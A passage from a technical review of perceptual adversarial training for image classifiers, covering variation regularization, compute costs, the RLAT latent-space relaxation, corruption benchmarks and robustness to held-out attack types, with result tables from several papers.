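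The predictions got the direction right but were often far too high. In two of twelve cases the measured loss was slightly or moderately above the prediction, so the fitted lines don't give a guarantee. The lines come from L∞, L2 and StAdv threat models, and the case for applying the idea to an LPIPS ball rests on how well it works in experiments.

#### Results with PAT

To estimate the largest gap, Dai and colleagues adapt Fast-LPA to move two images at once. Both start from the original with different random noise, because identical images would have no gap to widen. The attack pushes their logits apart and separately penalizes each image that leaves the ball. It keeps Fast-LPA's schedules for the penalty weight and step size, and it also has no final projection. The extra search makes training slower.

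Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet measuring the distance:

| Training ε | β | Clean | Union | LPA | PPGD | StAdv | L2 | L∞ | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.2% | 5.8% | 44.3% | 38.8% | 60.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 21.9% | 9.4% | 40.6% | 34.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% | 44.9% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 80.5% |
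| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% | 26.6% | 64.5% | 33.3% | 28.7% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 72.1% | 28.2% | 18.5% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 30.8% | 56.9% | 61.8% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 70.7% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in Dai and colleagues. β = 0 is ordinary PAT, and the PPGD and LPA tests use an AlexNet limit of 0.5.*

At ε = 0.5, the stronger penalty raises union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%. Most of the union gain comes from higher accuracy under StAdv, which had limited union accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement appears between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so the method is as sensitive to β as PAT is to ε.

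At ε = 1, regularization raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%, but union accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under L∞ attack, which was 28.7% before regularization and 29.4% after it. The one-point gain could also be chance. Dai and colleagues copied the β = 0 row from Laidlaw and colleagues instead of retraining that classifier, and they did not repeat the PAT runs. When they repeated a regularized L2 training run three times, accuracy under StAdv had a standard deviation of five points.

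Regularized PAT at ε = 0.5 is more usefully compared with ordinary PAT at ε = 1. It has slightly lower union accuracy (24.9% against 27.8%) but much higher clean accuracy (85.1% against 71.6%). If these figures hold up, the penalty provides most of the protection of a larger ball while avoiding most of the loss in clean accuracy. The same penalty reduced clean accuracy more in L∞ training of a smaller network, from 82.8% to 72.9%, while raising union accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6%.

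#### Testing with adapted attacks

A new defence should be tested with attacks adapted to it, because standard attacks may fail for reasons that an attacker could work around. Dai and colleagues tested their PAT classifiers with the existing forms of AutoAttack, StAdv, ReColorAdv, PPGD and LPA. They report no attack on these classifiers that was adapted to variation regularization.

They did look for misleading gradients in the networks they had trained with regularization on Lp attacks. At the perturbation limit used in training, the L∞-trained network's accuracy was 51.6% after the cross-entropy version of PGD and 48.8% after the version whose loss ignores the scale of the logits. FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack did not lower it further, which suggests that misleading gradients had not weakened the other attacks. This is good evidence for those networks, but the tests did not cover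 PAT classifiers or searches inside an LPIPS ball.

A penalty on gaps between logits encourages the network to shrink its logits, which is a particular concern for LPA because it weighs the margin between logits against a distance penalty. If all the logits halve, the gain from fooling the classifier also halves, and the distance penalty counts for twice as much by comparison. LPA tries several values of λ, which should offset part of this effect. StAdv and ReColorAdv, as Dai and colleagues describe them, also weigh a margin loss against a penalty on the size of the change.

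At ε = 0.5 the results fit this concern. With β = 0.1, accuracy falls by about seven points under each of the two AutoAttack tests and rises under all the other attacks. But two results suggest that much of the improvement is real. The projection experiment showed that a larger effective ball produces a similar pattern, with lower accuracy under L∞ and L2 and higher accuracy under StAdv. Accuracy also rises from 16.2% to 48.7% under PPGD, which does not weigh the loss against the distance.

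One check that needs little compute would be to rerun LPA after multiplying the classifier's logits by a range of positive constants, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions. ALMA, the attack by Rony and colleagues, would be a stronger test because rescaling the logits does not affect its measure of success.

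## Computing cost, a cheaper relaxation, and results on image corruptions

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attacks. Before each weight update, the training algorithm searches for a harmful change to the images in the batch, and every step of the search runs them through a network again. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per update, so the number of extra passes roughly measures the computation an attack adds.

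### Network passes per attack

PGD takes one forward and one backward pass per step. Fast-LPA also measures LPIPS, which takes a second forward pass at each step to set the step size and one more at the start to record the original image's activations.

| Attack with ten steps | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 |
| Fast-LPA, self-bounded | 21 | 11 |
| Fast-LPA, externally bounded | 31 | 21 |

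*Calculated from the formulas in Laidlaw and colleagues.*

Laidlaw and colleagues describe PAT as "nearly as fast as adversarial training". Self-bounded Fast-LPA makes 32 passes, 60% more than PGD's 20. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the attack takes 43% longer than PGD. The externally bounded version makes 52 passes, but the extra ones go through AlexNet, which needs much less computation than ResNet-50, so the pass count overstates the added computation.

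The figure of 11 backward passes may be one too high. The same passage of the paper says that Fast-LPA needs no more backward passes than PGD, and the pseudocode computes one gradient per step, for a total of ten.

PAT saves some of this work by using one forward pass to find the images that the classifier already gets wrong, then skipping them. PGD training could do the same, so this shortcut doesn't remove the difference in computation between the two attacks.

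The attacks used for testing need far more computation. Self-bounded LPA with a final bisection takes up to 412 forward and 212 backward passes, almost 20 times as many as Fast-LPA. PPGD can need 760 forward passes, mostly for its conjugate-gradient iterations and projections, so it takes more computation than LPA even though it is usually the weaker attack.

### Training times for PAT

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with self-bounded PAT in about 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. ImageNet-100 took about five days on four GPUs, or about 480 GPU-hours, which is 40 times as much computation. Full ImageNet has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100, so it would need roughly 200 GPU-days if computation grew in proportion to the number of classes.

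PAT takes less computation than training on several attack types at once. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all four of their non-LPIPS attacks, using either the average loss or the highest loss for each image. Both methods multiply the training time by the number of attacks. PAT took a quarter of the time, as expected if it takes about as long as training on a single attack, and still reached a higher union accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the researchers only had enough compute for a faster method that picks one attack at random for each training step.

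### Replacing the image search with a change to the activations

In a conference paper from August 2022, Kireev and colleagues tried to get the benefits of LPIPS with little more computation than a one-step attack. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs a network's internal layers instead of searching for an altered image.

The idea is easiest to see with a version of LPIPS that compares a single layer and skips the normalization. Split the classifier at that layer into a feature map φ, which turns the image into activations, and a head h, which turns the activations into logits. The classifier is then f(x) = h(φ(x)), and the attacker's problem is

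$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Now give the change in the activations its own name, u. In optimization, an extra variable of this kind is called a slack variable. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\,u}\ L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad u=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

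This is still the same problem. The second condition makes it hard, because it requires some real image x + δ to produce the change u. RLAT drops that condition:

$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)$$

What remains is an ordinary L2 attack on a hidden layer. The allowed set is a round ball, so the attack needs neither a penalty weight nor a special projection. One step of full length along the gradient gives an approximate answer:

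$$u=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_u L}{\|\nabla_u L\|_2}$$

The trainer adds u to the activations, computes the loss again and updates the weights. For example, if the gradient at a two-channel layer is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1, u is (0.06, 0.08).

LPIPS normally compares several layers, so RLAT adds a change at each of them. If g_l is the part of the network between one chosen layer and the next, and z₀ is the image, the activations are

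$$z_l=g_l(z_{l-1})+u_l$$

with a limit on the size of the changes. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the u_l together, so extra layers add little cost.

If the first layer's limit is large enough, the relaxed problem still covers every image that the original one allowed. Such an image can be reproduced by setting u₁ to the change it causes in the first layer and all later changes to zero. The highest relaxed loss is therefore at least as high as the highest loss over those images, so a network with a low relaxed loss would be safe against them too. But this argument assumes an exact solution, and one gradient step can miss the worst case by a wide margin, so RLAT gives no guarantee.

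### What the relaxation gives up

RLAT also trains on activations that no image can produce. Suppose an image has a single grey value t, and the feature map outputs t and t². At t = 0.5, the features are (0.5, 0.25). Let the loss be the second feature minus the first, and let ε = 0.1. Making the image lighter or darker moves both features in the same direction, so an attacker who has to supply a real image can raise the loss by only about 0.005. RLAT can lower the first feature while raising the second, which raises the loss by 0.141. The classifier is therefore trained against a loss increase almost 30 times as large as any real image within ε could cause.

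Such training may reduce clean accuracy without protecting against any real attack. It also weakens the connection to human perception. Researchers can show PAT's altered images to people or measure them with AlexNet, but RLAT produces only altered activations, so nobody can check whether a given ε corresponds to a visible change. Because it produces no images, RLAT also can't replace LPA or PPGD as a test of a trained classifier.

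The unreachable activations may also be useful. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) study a method with the same objective as single-layer RLAT. They suggest that training on activations that known inputs don't produce could help with failures that developers have not found. To keep the changes meaningful, they clip the altered activations to the range in the current batch.

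### Running times for RLAT

On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues measured these training times:

| Training method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8 |
| One-step Lp adversarial training | 1.3 |
| RLAT | 1.8 |
| PAT | 9.4 |

RLAT takes a little over twice as long as ordinary training, and PAT takes about five times as long as RLAT.

Based on a rough estimate from these times, the claim that PAT is nearly as fast as adversarial training is somewhat overstated, even when the comparison is with ten-step training. One-step Lp training adds one forward and one backward pass to each update and takes half an hour longer than ordinary training. Ten PGD steps would then add about five hours, for a total of 5.8 hours. PAT takes 9.4 hours, which is about 60% longer than that, roughly as expected from the pass counts, and seven times as long as one-step training.

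The comparison of running times on ImageNet-100 is less informative. Its PAT classifier is the ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on their own hardware, while Kireev and colleagues trained a different network for the other methods. So a difference in running time could come from the network, the hardware or the training method.

### Larger and cheaper training since RLAT

Casper and colleagues applied the hidden-layer approach to the full ImageNet dataset. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for one epoch (one pass through the data), which takes far less computation than the 90 epochs that PAT used on ImageNet-100. They made adversarial changes to the activations after the last group of convolutional layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies with PGD attacks on the pixels or with random hidden-layer changes of the same size as the adversarial ones.

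The researchers varied ε, saved networks at several points in training, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under 18 held-out attacks. The best combinations all came from training with adversarial changes to the hidden layer. Measured by the area under the curve of best combinations, hidden-layer training improved the trade-off 68% more than pixel training did. Random changes to that layer did worse, so the gain did not come merely from adding noise to the activations. The researchers had also planted backdoors in these networks for another part of the experiment. The results make the approach plausible at a larger scale, but the researchers compared it with training on pixel attacks, not with PAT.

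By 2025, researchers were using hidden-layer attacks mainly for other purposes. For example, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies them to language models that should refuse harmful requests.

One-step Lp training has also improved. It is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a one-step method that avoided this in every run on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 46.8%, against 37.3% for the standard one-step method, with only 1.02 times the computation. The result concerns pixel limits, so it doesn't reduce the computation PAT needs, but it suggests that one-step methods such as RLAT may have room to improve and that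 anyone using RLAT with a larger ε should check for catastrophic overfitting. No direct successor that reduces the computation for PAT or RLAT, or scales either of them up, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Relative error on random corruptions

Fog, motion blur and sensor noise also change images, but no attacker chooses the change. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built two test sets for such corruptions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The sets cover 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five levels of severity. Laidlaw and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, the part of ImageNet-C that covers the ImageNet-100 classes.

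They report the relative corruption error. For a classifier f and a corruption type c, it is

$$\text{relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

E is the error rate and s is the severity. AlexNet is a reference classifier here, not a measure of distance. If a corruption raises a classifier's error by 20 percentage points on average and AlexNet's by 40, the relative error is 0.5. The final score is the average over all 15 corruption types, and lower is better.

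| Training | CIFAR-10-C, all | ImageNet-100-C, all | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| L∞ attacks | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| L2 attacks | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

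*Relative corruption error in Laidlaw and colleagues. The last four columns are for ImageNet-100-C.*

PAT has the lowest overall score on both datasets, but its lead over L2 training is small. Any of the four kinds of adversarial training gives most of the improvement over ordinary training. L2 training does better than PAT on noise in CIFAR-10-C, at 0.16 against 0.22. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this, because random noise spreads evenly in all directions, as an L2 ball does. On weather effects in ImageNet-100-C, ordinary training has the lowest relative error.

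### Why lower relative error can mean more mistakes

Kireev and colleagues measured plain accuracy on ImageNet-100-C and found that the PAT classifier was correct on 45.2% of the corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary classifier.

The two results are compatible because relative error measures only how much accuracy a classifier loses, and PAT starts with lower accuracy. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues on unaltered ImageNet-100 images, self-bounded PAT scored 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. Suppose corruption reduces one classifier's accuracy from 89% to 48%, and another's from 73% to 45%. The second loses 28 points instead of 41, so its relative error is lower, but it still makes more mistakes. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label would get a perfect relative error of zero. With 100 equally common classes,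 it would be right 1% of the time.

Plain accuracy is usually more important than relative error when choosing a classifier for foggy or noisy photographs. Relative error is more useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is to corruption, but only when considered alongside its clean accuracy.

The 2.3-point gap does not precisely measure the effect of PAT, because the two classifiers use different networks as well as different training. Of the methods that Kireev and colleagues compared, PAT did best only at the highest of the five severity levels. A small loss of accuracy is most likely to make up for a low starting point when corruption is heavy.

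### RLAT on corrupted images

RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues report 80.6% for PAT in their main results but 82.4% in their more detailed results, so RLAT leads by either 3.5 or 1.7 points.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained their PAT classifier with a much smaller limit than the ones Laidlaw and colleagues tested against attacks. The instructions for their code list ε = 0.02 for it, while the original CIFAR-10 limits, 0.5 and 1, are 25 and 50 times as large. Kireev and colleagues chose their limits for accuracy on corrupted images, where the clean accuracy lost to a large ε can outweigh the benefit. For RLAT, they used 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet-100. RLAT's higher score on corruptions therefore doesn't show that it would resist attacks as well as PAT trained with the original limits.

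A more severe corruption should be further from the original image, but for several corruption types, most clearly elastic warping, the L2 distance falls as severity rises. This happens less often with LPIPS, which is why Kireev and colleagues preferred it to pixel distance for this task. RLAT also did better than their Lp adversarial training, which suggests that the choice of distance helped.

Simpler methods can be competitive if they are set up carefully. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image can make a network too specialized in one noise level, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch reduces this. RLAT gave further gains when combined with data augmentation methods such as AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image.

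### Random corruptions and deliberate attacks

PAT and RLAT do not train on the corruptions in these test sets, so the results show some transfer to unseen changes. Training on one kind of corruption doesn't always transfer to another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned copies of an image classifier on either blurred or noisy photographs, at three strengths each. Accuracy improved on new images with the same kind of corruption, but the gain did not carry over to the other kind. The blur and noise were not optimized to fool the classifier, despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

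Other methods train directly on the known corruption types. *AR2* (2025) repairs a trained network using copies of its training images corrupted with the standard functions. It outperformed three earlier methods across all 15 types. Any comparison between such a method and PAT would have to account for the fact that PAT does not train on these corruptions.

All these tests measure average accuracy over random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the change to a particular image that is most likely to cause an error. The ordinary classifier that beat PAT on ImageNet-100-C was right almost half the time, but when Laidlaw and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same 100 classes, its accuracy was 0% under L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv. Measuring accuracy on corrupted images therefore can't replace testing a classifier against held-out attacks.

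## Robustness to attack types left out of training

The main evidence for PAT comes from experiments in which Laidlaw and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with each of several methods, then ran the same attacks against every model. PAT trains only on LPIPS-based attacks, so the L∞, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv and JPEG attacks are all held out. The results date from 2020 and 2021, and other groups have since tested PAT against longer lists of attacks.

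### Results on CIFAR-10

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| TRADES, L∞ attacks | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 1.1% | 14.7% |
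| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% | 27.8% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in Laidlaw and colleagues. Union accuracy covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.*

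AlexNet-bounded PAT has a union accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 1.0% for training on L∞ attacks. But the PAT network is less accurate than the L∞-trained network both on unaltered images (71.6%, 15 points lower) and under L∞ attack (28.7%, compared with 49.0%). Training on L∞ attacks is therefore better for anyone who expects only those attacks. The PAT network is also easy to fool within its own threat model, where LPA reduces its accuracy to 9.8%.

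Most of the gain in union accuracy comes from StAdv, the warping attack. The L∞-trained and L2-trained networks score 4.8% and 7.8% under StAdv, so their union accuracy can't be higher than that. Without StAdv, L2 training could well beat AlexNet-bounded PAT, because its lowest score on the remaining attacks is 39.5%, compared with 28.7% for PAT. PAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore matters most to someone who expects warped images.

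L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv are the three non-LPIPS attacks that neither L2 training nor PAT used. Average accuracy against them is 33.6% for L2 training, 49.2% for self-bounded PAT and 53.6% for AlexNet-bounded PAT. These averages cover the same attacks for every network, unlike the published means for unseen attacks.

Training on the worst of the four attacks for each image gives 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy, almost the same as self-bounded PAT. But PAT trains faster and doesn't need the list of attacks in advance.

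Training on the worst of the four attack types can also do better than it did in the 2021 comparison. Dai and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, this way and reached 27.2% union accuracy with 77.8% clean accuracy. The union accuracy nearly matches that of AlexNet-bounded PAT, with higher clean accuracy and on a harder test, since their L∞ limit was 12/255 instead of 8/255. A larger network trained the same way reached only 5.0% union accuracy, which Dai and colleagues suggest may be due to too few passes through the data. The 2021 comparison therefore doesn't settle whether PAT is more robust than training on a known list of attacks.

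### Results on ImageNet-100

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| JPEG attacks | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One random attack per step | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
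| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 1.6% | 25.5% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in Laidlaw and colleagues. Union accuracy covers the five attacks from L∞ to ReColorAdv.*

These results are more favourable to PAT. AlexNet-bounded PAT and L2 training give accuracies within one point of each other on unaltered images and under L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. AlexNet-bounded PAT is 16 points more accurate under StAdv and 10 points more accurate under ReColorAdv, and its union accuracy is twice as high. Self-bounded PAT raises union accuracy further, to 32.5%, but its clean accuracy is about three points lower than that of L2 training.

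The comparison lacks a strong method that trains on multiple attacks. The only one included picks an attack at random for each step, and its union accuracy was 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on this dataset.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attacked an AlexNet-bounded PAT classifier for ImageNet-100 with PWCF, a general solver for constrained problems. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, PWCF succeeded on every validation image, while the earlier LPA attack succeeded on 97.0%. In a separate search for the closest adversarial examples to 85 images, PWCF found one well inside the limit for each. The paper concludes that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable limit.

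### How hard the tests were

PAT does best against StAdv and ReColorAdv, which were tested less thoroughly than the L∞ and L2 attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack only for L∞ and L2. The commands in *perceptual-advex* run StAdv and ReColorAdv as single attacks, with 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100. A stronger search over warps or colour changes might lower those scores, but these tests don't show whether it would lower PAT's more than the other methods'.

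Union accuracy also applies only to an attacker who uses one type of attack on each image. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring, warping and pixel changes in a single attack. It reduced a CIFAR-10 network to 3.6% accuracy even though they had trained the network against that combination. The PAT tests include no such combined attack, so 27.8% and 32.5% probably overstate how well PAT would do against an attacker who mixes methods.

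### The coverage explanation

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PAT's robustness to unseen attack types to the range of perturbations it covers. In their 2021 conference slides, they describe most known attack types as "subsets of the set of all imperceptible perturbations". If the LPIPS ball approximates that larger set, training on the ball should also protect against these attack types.

Measurements on ImageNet-100 show why an Lp ball can't replace an LPIPS ball. For adversarial examples made with all five held-out attacks, the Lp distances from the original images differed greatly between attack types, but attacks that people noticed about equally often had similar LPIPS distances.

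Suppose a faint noise pattern and a slight warp are equally hard to see. The noise has an L2 distance of 1 and the warp has an L2 distance of 8, while their LPIPS distances are 0.9 and 1.1. An L2 ball that includes the warp needs a radius of 8, so it also includes noise eight times as strong as the faint pattern. Training on such noise would badly damage the classifier. An LPIPS ball of radius 1.1 includes both changes but excludes the stronger noise.

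LPA also fooled the classifier on nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 attacks or StAdv, although those two groups only partly overlapped. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PAT protects against warping better than L2 training does.

This second piece of evidence is weak. At the limits in the main ImageNet-100 tests, LPA leaves every network with at most 2.4% accuracy. An attack that succeeds on almost every image will also succeed on nearly all the images where any other attack does, whether or not the attacks have anything in common. Two attacks can also succeed on the same image by changing it in different ways. LPA might fool a classifier on a picture of a cat by adding texture, while StAdv fools it on the same picture by bending the outline, and training on the added texture might not help the classifier handle the bent outline.

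The distance measurements are better evidence because they measure the changes themselves. But they show only that one LPIPS limit can apply similarly to different attacks. Training may still not cover all those kinds of change, because Fast-LPA finds only one altered version of each image at a time.

### Is it the metric or the penalty?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that PAT's transfer owes more to the form of its training attack than to LPIPS. They kept Fast-LPA's penalty on distance but replaced LPIPS with plain L2 distance:

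$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

As in Fast-LPA, the penalty weight λ rises about tenfold during the attack while the steps shrink. The schedule is the same for every image, so the size of the change depends on how much the attack gains from moving further. If the classifier is confidently right, a large change can gain enough to outweigh the penalty, but the attack barely changes an image that is already confidently misclassified. PGD instead makes changes of about the same size for every image.

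Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared their method with earlier ones, including PAT. They adjusted each method's attack settings so that all the networks had similar clean accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer than one at fixed limits. They report that their method's average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher than that of the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on ImageNet-100.

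They also offer a theoretical reason. Let L(ε) be the highest loss within an L2 distance of ε. By the envelope theorem, a result about how the best value of a constrained problem changes with the constraint, the slope of L at the matching radius is λ. If the training attack produces a change of length r and an unseen attack produces one of length r + Δ, the loss under the unseen attack is at most about

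$$L(r)+\lambda\Delta$$

With λ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the unseen attack can add only about 0.1 to the worst-case loss. But the approximation holds only for small Δ, and a barely visible warp can have an L2 distance many times larger than that of typical pixel noise. The argument is therefore of little use for StAdv, the attack where PAT's advantage over Lp training is greatest.

PAT's ablations support part of the argument, because adding a projection to training removed most of the union accuracy. The metric alone therefore doesn't produce the transfer. But a model can have a higher average accuracy and still score low under one attack, so the average can't replace union accuracy, which Laidlaw and colleagues mainly use to judge PAT.

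### Foreseen and unforeseen attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues call any held-out attack unseen. Dai and colleagues propose a stricter test, based on which altered images each side allows. Let S(x) be the set that the trainer uses for image x, and T(x) the set available to the attacker:

- The attack is foreseen if T(x) lies within S(x) for almost every image.
- The attack is unforeseen if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more.

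The distinction matters because it determines whether training can give any assurance. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets, and let L̂_S be the average worst-case loss on the training images. Then

$$L_T-\hat L_S=(L_T-L_S)+(L_S-\hat L_S)$$

The first bracket is the change in loss from facing a different set of attacks, and the second is the change from facing new images. If the training loss is 1.0, and the loss on new images is 1.2 under the same attacks and 2.0 under the attacker's set, then the total gap of 1.0 splits into 0.8 from the different attacks and 0.2 from the new images. For a foreseen attack the first bracket can't be positive, so low worst-case loss over S guarantees low loss over T, but this guarantee doesn't extend to unforeseen attacks.

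Many pairs of attacks fit neither definition. For example, an L∞ ball contains noise that no warp can produce, and warps can produce images far outside the ball. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues therefore let the attacker use the training attack as well as the new one, so that T always contains S.

They point out that the LPIPS attack is the strongest in the PAT experiments and "contains a large portion" of the other threat models. On this view, PAT's training already covers part of the held-out attacks, so its success against them is less surprising than the word "unseen" suggests.

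Based on the measured distances, the held-out attacks are best described as partly covered by training. On CIFAR-10, their average distance exceeded the training limit in both versions of PAT (0.88 against 0.5 for self-bounded, 1.13 against 1 for AlexNet-bounded), so at least some of the test images must lie beyond the limit. Fast-LPA also overshoots its limit, so the true gap between training and test distances is smaller than these figures suggest.

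Coverage would guarantee little here anyway, because the guarantee for foreseen attacks requires a low worst-case loss over S, and PAT's low accuracy under LPA shows that it doesn't achieve one. PAT's accuracy is higher under StAdv and ReColorAdv, which must be because those attacks explore much less of the ball than LPA does.

The held-out attacks may also have influenced the choice of ε. Laidlaw and colleagues say they used a smaller limit in self-bounded training because the two average distances differ, and they calculated those averages from the test attacks. PAT never trained on these attacks, but a defender facing an unknown attack could not measure its distance to set ε.

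### How the training radius changes the results

The table below puts together five PAT networks for CIFAR-10, in order of how far the average test attack exceeds the training limit.

| PAT version | ε | Average attack beyond limit | Clean | L∞ | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-bounded | 0.5 | 126% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Self-bounded | 0.4 | 120% | 84.1% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
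| Self-bounded | 0.5 | 76% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| AlexNet-bounded | 0.7 | 61% | 80.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% | 16.7% |
| AlexNet-bounded | 1 | 13% | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

*The first row is from Dai and colleagues and the others are from Laidlaw and colleagues. The third column compares each ε with the average distances of 1.13 (AlexNet) and 0.88 (self-bounded). The figure for ε = 0.4 is approximate, because each self-bounded network measures distance differently.*

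When the average test attack's LPIPS distance from the original image is more than twice the training limit, PAT's union accuracy is about as low as that of L2 training (4.0%) or TRADES (4.6%). For PAT to be robust to the test attacks, its LPIPS ball therefore has to be large enough to come close to them.

AlexNet-bounded PAT outperforms self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 mostly because its effective ball is larger, which also explains much of its lower clean accuracy. Among the three AlexNet-bounded networks, a larger ε steadily raises accuracy under StAdv and lowers both accuracy under L∞ attack and clean accuracy.

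To check this explanation, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AlexNet-bounded network with ε = 0.7, which they considered comparable to self-bounded training at 0.5. They say that the average attack then lies about 80% beyond the limit, but its distance of 1.13 is only 61% larger than 0.7. Union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%, as the explanation predicts. But this is lower than the 21.9% of self-bounded PAT, even though the test attacks were closer to the limit than they were for that network. Unless this difference is due to chance, radius can't be the whole explanation. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so chance is possible.

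Dai and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why distance from the training set matters:

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{a\in T(x)}\ \min_{b\in S(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big]$$

As in the variation bound, h gives the network's features or logits, and ρ and σ are constants. For each image a that the attacker could use, the formula finds the image b in S (the set of changes used in training) that the network treats most similarly to a. It then takes the largest difference between any a and its match. A larger S makes a close match more likely. An image outside S does no extra harm if the network responds to it as it does to some image in S. Because the formula measures distance in the network's own outputs, the LPIPS distances in the table don't determine its value.

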